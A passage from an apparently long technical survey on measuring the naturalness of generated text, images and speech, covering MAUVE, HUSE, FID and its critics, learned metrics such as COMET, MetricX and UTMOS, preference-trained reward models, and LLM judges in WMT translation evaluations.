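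MAUVE avoids infinite values by comparing $P$ and $Q$ with a mixture of the two. An equal mixture has 75% jokes and 25% stories, and the divergences from it are 0.29 for the generator and 0.14 for people. MAUVE then converts each divergence to a number between 0 and 1. Repeating this for every mixture traces a curve, and the area under the curve is the MAUVE score, which is 1 if the distributions are identical.

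Pillutla and colleagues tested MAUVE on eight set-ups of GPT-2, which combined four model sizes with two ways of choosing the next word. People compared the set-ups' continuations of web texts. MAUVE's ranking of the set-ups had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking by human-likeness, with two pairs of neighbours in the wrong order. This is a good result, but the test was narrow because all eight set-ups used versions of one model.

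### Natural sentences from a dull generator

A chatbot that answers every remark with "That sounds great!" would fool someone who saw only one reply. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, designed a measure called HUSE to catch such generators. They begin with the best possible judge. If half the sentences are human, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a person wrote sentence $y$:

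$$P(\text{human} \mid y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)}$$

The judge therefore needs only two numbers, the probability that people would write the sentence and the probability that the model would, and should answer "human" when the first is larger. The model's probability can be taken from the model itself. To estimate the human probability, Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 people rate how typical each sentence was. On Reddit comments, these ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentences occurred. A simple classifier then uses the two numbers to predict who wrote each sentence. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means that it does no better than chance and 0 means that it is always right.

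One chat model, set to favour its most probable words, scored 0.92 when the classifier had only the human ratings. The classifier was wrong 46% of the time, close to guessing. When it also had the model's probabilities, the score fell to 0.49 and the error rate to about 25%. At the model's ordinary setting, the score was 0.56 with or without the probabilities. The setting that favours probable words would have looked much better on human ratings alone, but it made the model easier to distinguish from people because its replies were less varied.

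Each of those safe replies may still have been natural, because lack of variety is a fault of a collection rather than of any single reply. FID, MAUVE and HUSE estimate how far a generator's output as a whole differs from human work, so they don't measure whether a particular sentence or image is natural.

Scoring a single output by its probability doesn't work either. Theis gives the example of a simulated coin that lands on heads slightly more often than tails. The most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is 1,000 heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a bug. Theis instead proposes

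$$U(x) = -\log_2 P(x) - K(x)$$

where $K(x)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. For a fair coin, the first term is 1,000 for every sequence of 1,000 tosses. A very short program can print 1,000 heads, so $U$ is close to 1,000 and marks the sequence as unrealistic. A typical jumble of heads and tails has no description much shorter than itself, so $U$ is near 0. Unfortunately, no program can calculate $K$ for every sequence. The formula can guide the design of practical scores, but nobody can use it directly.

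### Liked, detected or unnatural

People's answers to the real-or-generated question depend partly on what they like, although the question was meant to avoid opinions about quality. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made and then named a favourite. The median score was 60% correct. After adjustment for differences between people and between pictures, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite.

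People named their favourite last, so believing that a person had painted a picture may have made them like it more. In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, which Chen and colleagues reanalysed, 230 people instead rated each poem before guessing its author. Each extra point on the seven-point rating scale went with a chance of answering "human" that was 11.5 percentage points higher. Neither study proves causation, but both suggest that a generator could do better on a real-or-generated test by making its output more pleasant.

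People can still prefer output that they believe AI made. In the picture test, 23% of people who judged their own favourite thought that AI had made it.

A program may also detect generated output from traces that listeners can't hear. If a speech generator added a tone above the range of human hearing, a detector could identify every clip, but the voice would sound just as natural. Deepfake detectors have picked the more natural of two speech clips only 38% and 47% of the time, which is worse than guessing. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in edited images. Three judge models all accepted some images that were statistically far from real photographs, and all rejected some that were close to them. These examples were hand-picked extremes, so they don't show how common the mismatch is.

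If naturalness is about how output seems to people, it is too strict to require that no possible program can distinguish the output from human work. A defender of this view could limit the programs to features that people notice, but the result would then depend on choosing the right features, which has been a persistent problem for FID.

### Criticism of FID and the replies

Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 real-or-fake answers from over 1,000 people about images from 41 generators. On three of four image collections, the images people most often mistook for real came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. FID often gave better scores to generative adversarial networks, an older type of generator. Stein and colleagues attribute much of the problem to Inception-v3, which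 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. On portraits, the regions it relied on most were typically outside the face. Using features from DINOv2 instead, a network trained without category labels, removed the discrepancy with human judgements.

FID can rate generated images above real ones. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared images with the training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection. Real ImageNet photographs held out for testing had an FID of 1.68, while several existing generators scored better, below 1.5. But when 17 people compared sets of images, they preferred the real photographs even to images from the best generator in the study, which had an FID of 0.77. Yang and colleagues therefore average the distance over six networks and scale it so that the real test photographs score 1. The same generator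 scored 1.89 on this measure, which fits the human preferences better, but Yang and colleagues don't regard it as a replacement for human evaluation.

Another alternative, CMMD, takes its features from CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, and doesn't assume that the features follow a bell curve. But *CADMA* (2026) points out that CMMD, like FID, combines realism and variety in one number, so a better score doesn't show which of the two improved. A score based on newer features is also a less independent check when the generator was built on the same features. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026), for example, tested a generator built on DINOv2 features, so CMMD is a more independent check on it than a DINOv2 score.

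*When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) defends automated scores such as FID as an essential, reproducible baseline when large human studies are impractical, while accepting that FID can agree poorly with human judgement. Reproducibility is an advantage over listening tests, where a sample's score depends on the other samples in the test, but it doesn't help if the automated score consistently ranks the wrong generator first.

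Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, argue that part of the problem is that people read FID as a measure of how good each image is. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that refines a picture over many steps. More steps raised the images' scores on ImageReward, a reward model, but worsened FID measured against COCO, a set of photographs of everyday scenes. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from a single pattern in the features, which Lee and Kim link to simple composition. With more steps, the images shifted further towards single, uncluttered subjects, while COCO has many crowded scenes. The increase in FID reflected a real difference in what the pictures showed, rather than in how real each one looked.

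The video version of the distance has the opposite fault, because it can miss flicker that viewers would notice at once. Its usual features come from a network trained to recognise actions and respond only weakly to flicker, so a clip can score well if each frame looks realistic. Features from another video network, VideoMAE-v2, make the same formula more sensitive to flicker.

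## Models trained on human judgements as substitutes for raters

FID and similar metrics compare outputs using features that a network learned for another task. Some researchers instead train a model directly on people's ratings and choices, and argue that with enough of this data the model can replace the raters.

The case for these models starts from the fact that people agree about naturalness more often than they would by chance. If most listeners find one voice more robotic than another, something in the recordings must account for it. A network trained on enough rated recordings can learn to detect it, even if no researcher can describe it. The network only needs to predict what raters would say about as well as another rater could. Like FID, a trained model also gives reproducible scores, which listening tests do not.

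### Why counting shared words was not enough

Earlier automatic metrics were not trained on human ratings. BLEU (2002, for translation) and ROUGE (2004, for summaries) count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference. If the reference is "The museum closes at five," the false sentence "The museum opens at five" shares four of its five words with it. The correct sentence "It shuts at 5 p.m." shares only "at", so it scores far lower than the false one.

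Metrics that compare text with a reference became less reliable as generators improved. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) argue in *COMET* that this happened to BLEU because neural translation systems often depart from the word-by-word structure of the source, so a good translation may look quite unlike the reference. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found a similar problem with ROUGE in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. ROUGE picked the summary people preferred in about 57% of pairs from a model trained to imitate human summaries, but in only about 50%, no better than guessing, when both summaries came from a better model trained on human preferences.

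### Predicting a rating

One way to train a replacement is regression, in which a model sees an output and predicts the number that raters gave it. COMET, the translation metric that Rei and colleagues built, starts with a network that learned from text in many languages by filling in hidden words. This network turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Averaging over the words gives one list for the source sentence ($s$), one for the machine translation ($h$) and one for the human reference ($r$). COMET then combines them:

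$$x = [\,h;\; r;\; h \odot s;\; h \odot r;\; |h - s|;\; |h - r|\,]$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists entry by entry, and the bars mean taking the size of the difference for each entry. If the translation's list began with 0.9 and 0.2 and the reference's with 0.8 and 0.7, the differences would begin with 0.1 and 0.5. The larger one might reflect a change in meaning. A small second network turns $x$ into a predicted rating $\hat{y}$, and training reduces the average squared error over $N$ rated translations:

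$$L = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

If the model predicts 70 for a translation that a rater gave 90, the squared error is 400, and the training program adjusts both networks slightly so that the next prediction is higher. It repeats this for thousands of translations.

Training on human ratings can also remove some of their noise. Suppose one rater gives a translation 60 and another gives an almost identical one 80. If the model predicts the same number $p$ for both, the total squared error is $(60 - p)^2 + (80 - p)^2$, which is lowest at $p = 70$, the average. Random harshness and carelessness therefore tend to cancel out, so the prediction can be closer to the average of many raters than one rater's score would be, although any bias that all the raters share remains.

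Rei and colleagues tested COMET on 18 language pairs from the 2019 WMT evaluation. Their best version learned from comparisons instead of ratings, by moving the better translation's vector closer to those of the source and the reference. It agreed with people more often than BLEU did for all 18 language pairs, though the difference was negligible for Russian to English. For English to Czech, the Kendall correlation was 0.36 with BLEU and 0.60 with COMET, so the share of translation pairs ranked in the right order rose from 68% to 80%. For German to English, that share rose only from 53% to 60%. The test covered only the easier cases, because WMT had dropped any pair of translations whose human scores differed by 25 points or less out of 100.

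The quality of the ratings seems to matter as well as their number. A version of COMET that learned from 12,000 translations with errors marked by trained annotators did about as well as one that learned from 173,000 translations scored by how much editing they needed. The two datasets also covered different subjects and languages, so the comparison is rough.

### A current translation metric

MetricX-25, from Google, uses the same principle with a much larger network. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, 2025) started from Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, and replaced the part that writes text with one that outputs a score. They trained the model in two stages on ratings from past WMT evaluations. The first stage used scores from 0 to 100, given mostly by non-expert raters between 2015 and 2023, in nearly 50 language pairs. The second stage mixed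 these with professional translators' MQM scores, which cover far fewer language pairs. A label in the input indicates which kind of score the model should predict.

The table shows the percentage of translation pairs on which reference-based versions of the model agreed with expert raters. Ties count as a possible answer, so chance agreement is not 50%.

| Ratings used in training | English to German | Japanese to Chinese |
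|---|---|---|
| Mostly non-expert scores only | 50.4% | 54.5% |
| Expert MQM scores only | 54.7% | 56.4% |
| Non-expert scores, then both kinds | 55.7% | 58.2% |

Both kinds of rating were useful, the non-expert scores because they cover more languages and the expert scores because they are more reliable. A model can use both even though they are on different scales. Juraska and colleagues trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences between versions could be due to chance.

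The version entered in the 2025 competition works with or without a reference. For English to German, it agreed with experts on 55.5% of pairs with a reference and 54.8% without one. Its predecessor, MetricX-24, has a smaller network and agreed with them on 53.2% with a reference, but it was slightly better at ranking whole systems for that language pair.

### Predicting how speech will be rated

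Saeki, Xin and colleagues (2022) built *UTMOS* to predict mean opinion scores for speech in the VoiceMOS Challenge 2022, a competition that supplied 4,974 English training clips with about eight ratings each. A network that learned the patterns of speech from unlabelled recordings turns the sound wave into features for each short slice of the clip. Further layers score each slice, and the average of these scores is the predicted rating.

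Some listeners are stricter than others, and each listening test has its own biases. During training, the model therefore also receives one code for the listener and another for the test, so that a strict listener's low scores count less against the clip. To score new clips, the model uses an extra code that stands for the average listener. Leaving out the listener codes lowered the rank correlation for single Chinese clips from 0.87 to 0.83 but made almost no difference in English.

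The complete UTMOS system, which combined many such networks with simpler models, reached a rank correlation of 0.897 with listeners' average scores for single English clips. This is high, but 175 of the 187 speech systems in the test also had clips in the training data. Most of the test therefore measured how well UTMOS rated new clips from familiar speech systems, which is easier than rating clips from new ones.

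In the competition's Chinese section, the organisers provided ratings for only 136 training clips, so Saeki and colleagues recruited 32 listeners to rate more, with about two ratings per clip. For clips that also had official ratings, the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.757. UTMOS reached 0.893 on the test clips, so its predictions correlated more strongly with the official scores than the average of about two new ratings did. The two figures come from different clips, and a larger panel would probably have done better, but this is about the best evidence in the study that a model could replace a small panel. Researchers widely use a simplified version of UTMOS to score synthetic speech, according to *SAMOS* (2024).

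### Learning from choices

Reward models usually learn from choices between two outputs. The training method uses the same Bradley–Terry formula that turns raters' choices into a ranking of generators. Here, though, a neural network calculates a score $r$ for each single output, so it can also score outputs that nobody has compared. If people preferred output $w$ to output $l$, dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $e^{r_w}$ gives the model's predicted chance of that choice:

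$$P(w \text{ beats } l) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

The chance depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Writing $\sigma$ for this function of the gap, the loss for one comparison is

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$$

| Score gap in favour of the preferred output | Predicted chance of the choice people made | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| -2 | 12% | 2.13 |
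| -1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 |

At each step, the network scores both outputs, and training adjusts the network to raise the preferred output's score, $r_w$, relative to the other's, $r_l$. The push to widen the gap is proportional to $1 - \sigma(r_w - r_l)$. This is 0.88 when the preferred output scores 2 points lower and 0.12 when it scores 2 points higher, so training concentrates on the pairs that the model gets wrong.

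A single choice doesn't record how much better the preferred output was, but many choices together can. Suppose 73 of 100 raters prefer output A to output B. With a gap of $g$ in A's favour, the average loss is

$$-0.73 \log \sigma(g) - 0.27 \log \sigma(-g)$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(g) = 0.73$, at a gap of about 1. If 88 raters had preferred A, the best gap would be 2. The model can learn this even if each pair has only one rater, provided that the data contain many similar pairs.

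The formula assumes that one number per output is enough to describe raters' preferences. If half the raters prefer a dramatic picture and half prefer a plain one, the best-fitting gap between the two pictures' scores is 0, the same as if no rater had a preference. The formula also can't represent a cycle in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

### Preferences about summaries

Stiennon and colleagues applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts. They hired labellers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, trained them, and collected 64,832 choices between summaries. They counted a summary as good if it faithfully conveyed the post to someone who couldn't read it, so naturalness was at most a small part of the judgement. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

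A reward model with 6.7 billion parameters agreed with a labeler on 69.7% of pairs of summaries from one summariser, while two labelers agreed with each other on 70.8%. On news articles, which the reward model had never seen in training, the figures were 66.5% and 66.9%. The model therefore agreed with a labeler almost as often as another labeler did, though the combined judgement of several labelers was still better.

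The reward model also detected changes that word counting would mostly miss. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which leaves nearly all the words in place, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, the model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76% of the time.

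Between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons, doubling the training data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. If the trend continued, half a million comparisons would raise accuracy only about 3 points above what 64,000 had achieved. Once a model is nearly as good as a single rater, it may not improve much further on the same kind of output.

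### Preferences about pictures and video

*ImageReward* (2023) used 8,878 prompts that users had written for image generators. Expert annotators rated the resulting pictures for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them by preference. Ranking yields many comparisons for little extra work, since a ranking of six pictures contains 15 pairs. Two months of annotation produced 136,892 pairs, or about 15 per prompt. These give less information than the same number of separate choices, because an annotator who misplaces one picture can get several pairs wrong.

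*Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected choices from people using a web app to generate pictures. A user writes a prompt, sees two pictures and picks one or declares a tie, and the app then replaces the rejected picture with a new one. A later version of the dataset has over a million examples. These users know what they wanted from the prompt, which a hired annotator has to guess. PickScore, a model trained on their choices, predicted human preferences better than any other publicly available score at the time.

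*Pick-a-Pic* records which user made each choice, so rewards can also be fitted to individual users whose tastes differ. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 users with the most comparisons and tests it on 50 held-out choices per user. A personal reward can predict what one user will pick, but it does not provide a single standard that could substitute for raters in general.

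*An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting* (2024) describes another model from the same period, the Human Preference Score, which came from a classifier trained on people's choices among generated images. HPSv3 is a later version, and VideoReward extends preference training to generated video. Some newer reward models judge video together with its sound, or aim to cover all media.

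Image preferences include much besides naturalness, so researchers who wanted to measure naturalness with the same method would have to ask about it separately.

### One job in two research fields

Gehrmann sees metrics and reward models as doing much the same job, and points out that models in both research fields can pick up irrelevant patterns from human judgements. Gehrmann analysed citations in up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025. Citations between the fields made up less than 10% of the total, while nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers were to other work on reward models.

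The separation between evaluation metrics and reward models is fairly recent. Researchers used BLEU and ROUGE as training rewards in the 2010s, and later also used BLEURT, a learned metric from 2020. But Stiennon and colleagues compared their reward model with ROUGE, not with the learned metrics that translation researchers already had.

To show the consequences of this, Gehrmann ran a translation metric, CometKiwi, on a benchmark for reward models. CometKiwi is a 2022 metric related to COMET that has 550 million parameters and needs no reference translation. The benchmark's creators had concluded that its hard pairs, in which people had rated two translations similarly, required more sophisticated models, but they had not tried any translation metric. The table shows how often CometKiwi and the benchmark's two best models picked the translation that people had rated higher.

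| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o on both directions out of English but lost badly on both directions into English. It was worse overall, averaging 68% over the four directions against GPT-4o's 72%. The experiment still supports Gehrmann's complaint, because a small, cheap model from the neighbouring field beat the best results on the benchmark for English to Chinese. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results give little evidence of how CometKiwi would compare with the judge models of 2026.

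### Trained models against judge models

Gehrmann's other experiment used the dataset from *SEAHORSE* (2023), which has more than 96,000 summaries in six languages. Trained full-time annotators answered yes-or-no questions about each summary, including whether it was grammatical and whether everything in it came from the article. *SEAHORSE* then fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter language model on the answers to each question.

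The correlation between these models and the annotators was 0.86 for needless repetition, 0.59 for whether the content came from the article, and 0.45 for grammar, the question closest to naturalness. The annotators also agreed least on grammar after correcting for chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.35. They gave the same answer on grammar 89% of the time, but mostly because both said yes.

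Gehrmann gave several judge models the annotators' instructions and asked whether each summary's content came from the article. The best judge's correlation with the annotators' answers was 0.50, against 0.59 for the model trained on *SEAHORSE* ratings. Still, that judge gave the annotators' answer 73.9% of the time, about as often as two annotators agreed with each other (73%).

The comparison may not be quite fair to either side, because the two results probably come from different sets of summaries. Gehrmann could test the judge models on only 7,793 of the 18,330 test summaries, since some source articles were unavailable, while the trained model's 0.59 is the figure *SEAHORSE* reports for the full test set. Gehrmann concludes that it is still unclear whether judge models have caught up with trained ones on this task.

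*BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a closer comparison for models that score written answers to questions about images. It tests several ways of turning one model into a scorer, with about 200,000 preference pairs for training. Before training on these pairs, the model averaged 53.1% on one benchmark when asked to name the better of two answers. After training, it averaged 73.1%. A version that outputs a score instead of naming a winner, trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged 75.6%. On a second benchmark, the best version wrote out its reasoning before choosing, but it had also been trained.

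These results suggest that human judgements add something that a general model of that size lacks. But developers no longer rely on people alone for these judgements. In *Learning What Matters*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 414,000 preference pairs from seven collections, three of which contained AI-generated preferences. They kept the 321,000 pairs on which three judge models agreed with each other and with the original label. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on these pairs scored 73.1% on the benchmark where GPT-4o scored 65.8%. The filter presumably removed many labelling mistakes, but it also removed human preferences that the three judges didn't all share, and those are the cases where asking people is most useful.

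### New outputs and new ratings

A model trained on human judgements can fail on outputs unlike those its raters saw. Stiennon and colleagues used their reward models to compare a post's title with the same title written twice. The larger model scored the doubled title higher about 42% of the time, although hardly any reader would prefer it. Presumably few summaries in the training data had that fault, so training did little to make the model penalise it. A model can also fail when a new generator makes a new kind of mistake, and UTMOS has performed close to chance on recent generated speech.

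The model's scores also depend on who rated its training data and what question they were asked. In the test by Onda and colleagues, Japanese and native English listeners rated the same recordings differently. Two models trained on these two sets of ratings would therefore score the same voice differently, and each would be right for its own group of listeners.

Defenders reply that developers can collect new judgements and retrain the model. For example, each year's WMT evaluation produces ratings for training later versions of MetricX. Its developers also write artificial examples of rare faults, such as a fluent translation of the wrong sentence, so that they can train the model on these faults without waiting for a generator to produce them.

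New ratings help more in some cases than in others. Adding the ratings from the 32 extra listeners raised a single UTMOS network's rank correlation for Chinese speech systems from 0.961 to 0.972, but barely changed it for individual clips. Researchers also tested the *SEAHORSE* models on an older set of summaries in 45 languages. On whether the content came from the article, the *SEAHORSE* model reached a correlation of 0.52, the same as a model trained on that set's own ratings. On whether the summary was comprehensible, it reached only 0.15, compared with 0.35 for the model trained on the older set.

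Developers also need new human ratings to tell when a scoring model has gone wrong and needs retraining. Juraska and colleagues still call human evaluation the most reliable way to assess translation, and justify automatic metrics on the grounds that repeating it for every new model is expensive and slow. A trained scoring model can therefore replace raters for the many small comparisons between rounds of human evaluation, but developers still need people to check it whenever the generators change.

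## General models as judges that follow written instructions

Developers could switch a judge model from scoring how natural a voice sounds in general to scoring how natural it sounds for a non-native speaker by changing one sentence in its instructions. To do the same with a model trained on ratings, they would have to collect new ratings and retrain it. Researchers already give human raters written criteria, and supporters of judge models argue that a general model able to understand those criteria can also apply them.

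General models may also recognise faults that are rare in the ratings used to train metrics. In the 2025 WMT evaluation, some translation systems wrote Serbian in the Latin script when the task called for Cyrillic. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested how well automated scores could identify translations that raters had given less than 10 out of 100. They used F1, a measure that is lowered by both missed failures and false alarms. For Serbian, Claude 4 reached 73% with a short prompt and no special training. COMET22, a trained metric from 2022, reached 42%, and a second human rater reached 86%. Claude 4 had the highest average F1 of all the automated scores across six languages.

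### From a prompt to a verdict

A judge's prompt contains the criterion, the output, any context such as the sentence to translate, and the answer format. It can be very short. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, asked GPT-5.4 for a quality score for each translation, with no list of errors or justification. They tried six kinds of prompt, dropped those that did no better than older trained metrics, and chose the cheapest of the remaining ones that worked about equally well. They did no training, but used human ratings from past WMT evaluations to choose the prompt.

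*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) instead prompts GPT-4.1 mini separately for fluency, accuracy and consistency. The fluency prompt includes only the translation, because a model given the source too might mark down fluent text for an error in meaning. The accuracy prompt includes both texts. If the source means that the museum closes at five, "The museum opens at five" should pass the fluency check and fail the accuracy check. The consistency prompt covers the whole translated document and checks that names and terms stay the same.

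For each error, the model quotes the faulty words, gives a short reason and rates the severity from 1 to 4. The translation's score is minus the sum of the severities, so errors of 2, 1 and 3 give -6. A separate fluency check should measure naturalness more closely than one overall score does, but Kim and colleagues had no human ratings to compare it with.

Their rankings give some reason for caution. For Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, machine translations corrected by people came first, while translations people wrote from scratch came 15th. Kim and colleagues suggest that the judge may give higher scores to polished text, or lower scores to the freer choices translators make when they start from scratch. If the second explanation is right, the judge could be giving translations lower scores for being natural.

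A judge can also compare two outputs and pick one. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) popularised this method. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on more than 80% of comparisons between chatbot answers, about as often as people agreed with one another. That result is now mostly of historical interest because the models are long out of date and people were choosing the better answer, not the more natural one.

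Zheng and colleagues also found that judges were often swayed by the order of the answers, usually favouring the first. Their remedy was to ask the judge twice with the order swapped, and to count a win only if the same answer won both times. Suppose a judge scores two recordings out of 10 and adds half a point to whichever comes first, and that recording A deserves 0.3 points more than B. A wins by 0.8 when it comes first but loses by 0.2 when it comes second, so the result is a tie.

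Averaging the two gaps would recover A's true lead, since (0.8 - 0.2)/2 = 0.3 and the bonus for coming first cancels out. Either method doubles the computation. Developers can also try to reduce the bias by changing the prompt. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) includes a judge prompt with an instruction to ignore which translation is labelled A. This takes less computation, but a model that favours the first answer may continue to do so despite the instruction.

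### Translation judges in 2025 and 2026

Lavie and colleagues compared 48 automated scores with human ratings. These included 12 general models, which all received the same short instructions and no examples. To measure agreement on whole translation systems, they used soft pairwise accuracy. For each pair of systems, a significance test produces a p-value, which here shows how easily chance could explain one system's lead. One p-value comes from the human ratings and one from the automated score, and the measure averages their closeness over all pairs:

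$$\text{SPA} = \text{average of } \left(1 - |p_{\text{human}} - p_{\text{auto}}|\right)$$

If the human ratings give 0.02 and the automated score gives 0.30, the pair counts for 0.72. The penalty for an automated score is therefore smaller for an uncertain mistake than for a confident one.

Single translations were compared in pairs, with both translations in a pair coming from the same source passage. The measure was the share of pairs in which the automated score and the rater agreed on which translation was better or that the two were equal. The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with a human reference.

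| Automated score | How it works | Whole systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Judge model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | Judge based on o3, a reasoning model, with a reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | Judge model | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| YiSi-1 | Compares word meanings with a reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Counts character sequences shared with a reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
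| MetricX-25 | Trained on human ratings | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| COMET22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |

The judge models were the best at ranking translation systems, but chrF, which only compares character sequences, was better at scoring individual translations. On that task, GPT-4.1 did no better than a control metric that ignored the source text and scored 0.494.

Ties probably explain part of this. Another control metric used only the source, so it gave every translation of a passage the same score. It was right in 19% of pairs, the ones where raters also gave equal scores. Picking a winner at random would be right in half of the remaining pairs, or about 40% of all pairs, but Claude 4 was right in only 35%. It more likely gave many translations the same round number, which counts as a mistake whenever the rater saw a difference, than compared single translations worse than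 chance, since it was so good at ranking systems.

Lavie and colleagues were surprised by how well the simple metrics did and do not settle on an explanation. They note that the passages were longer and harder than in earlier years and that the evaluation covered more languages. They also checked whether developers had tuned some translation systems to score well on particular metrics, which would make those metrics less reliable. When they kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on whole systems and GPT-4.1 slipped from 0.849 to 0.840, halving GPT-4.1's lead.

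Metrics such as chrF also depend on a good reference. Their agreement with human judgement on whole systems was about 0.15 lower in languages with poor references than in those with good ones. In the two language pairs with no reference, English to Italian and English to Maasai, the judge model GEMBA-v2, which prompts GPT-4.1 mini, scored highest on whole systems (0.764), and another judge model, TASER-Ref, scored highest on single translations (0.528).

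In 2026 the best judge models led on both measures even where references were available. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces some of the official results for eight language pairs.

| Automated score | How it works | Whole systems | Single translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Judge model | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Judge model | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Counts shared character sequences | 0.890 | 0.601 |
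| COMET22 | Trained on human ratings | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| xCOMET-XXL | Trained on human ratings | 0.822 | 0.540 |
| gemba-poly | Judge based on Llama 3.3 70B | 0.884 | 0.510 |

These numbers aren't comparable with those from 2025. chrF is a fixed formula, yet its score for whole systems went from 0.789 to 0.890, so the test must have changed. WMT had switched to the side-by-side form of error span annotation, and its references were now corrected machine translations or synthetic ones. The measure for single translations was also new. It correlates differences in human scores with differences in automated scores, so a tie lowers a judge's score less than it did in 2025.

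Comparisons within each year are safer. On whole systems, the best judge's lead over chrF shrank from 0.060 in 2025 to 0.034 in 2026. On single translations, the best judges went from slightly behind chrF to well ahead of it. Better models are a likely reason, but the new measure may account for some of the change.

A table in *Hy-MT3* shows that the judge based on Llama 3.3 70B did worse than chrF on both measures, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the judge models clearly beat conventional metrics. The choice of model evidently matters a great deal. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that even open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, using a single prompt, ranked translation systems better than trained metrics did.

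A detailed rubric seems to matter less. The Tencent team's judge, TransRubric, checks each translation against a list of error types and severities. Running on Gemini 3.6 Flash, its agreement with raters averaged 0.832 over the two measures, compared with 0.830 for the official entry based on the same model. The rubric does also produce a list of errors, which can help developers.

*Hy-MT3* also compares TransRubric, this time run on two other models, with ten professional annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. English translation experts revised the annotators' scores, and the average of the revised scores was the standard. TransRubric picked the better of two translations 59.9% of the time, more often than seven of the ten annotators, whose average was 54.7%. This is good evidence that a judge can match a single professional, especially because the standard was based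 on the annotators' scores and so probably favoured them.

In the same test, ten TransRubric scores for the same translation had a standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators' scores. This difference means less than it seems to, because the TransRubric scores came from one program run ten times, while the annotators were ten different people.

### A test of naturalness in speech

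The WMT ratings cover accuracy as well as naturalness, but in *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked specifically about naturalness. They had six speech generators read Chinese, English and mixed-language sentences in voices copied from short recordings, then grouped the clips into 99,000 pairs. Over two months, 69 raters from a data company in China marked whether each clip contained the right words, then said which clip in the pair sounded slightly or much more natural, or called a tie.

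Two raters judged each pair, and a third joined if they disagreed. Zhang and colleagues ignored the size of the preference and sorted the pairs by how well the raters agreed:

- In 51.5% of pairs, all the raters gave the same answer.
- In 17.2%, two gave the same answer and the third differed only by a tie, for example two votes for clip A and one tie.
- In the remaining 31%, two raters chose one clip and the third chose the other, or all three gave different answers.

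Two randomly chosen raters gave the same answer 50.7% of the time, or 69.0% excluding ties. For ordinary speech, again excluding ties, they agreed on 74.4% of Chinese pairs but only 61.7% of English pairs. Most of the raters were native Mandarin speakers, so the data mainly reflect what sounds natural to them.

For the test, Zhang and colleagues dropped ties and pairs in which one clip was much harder to understand, as measured by a speech recogniser. They then took 1,000 pairs on which the raters were unanimous. A third rater joined only after a disagreement, so "unanimous" nearly always means that two people agreed. The table shows how often each automated score picked the clip the raters preferred.

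| Type of score | Example | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser's error rate | Word error rate | 57.9% |
| Distance from real speech | Fréchet audio distance | 48.6% |
| Predictor of listeners' ratings | UTMOS | 53.7% |
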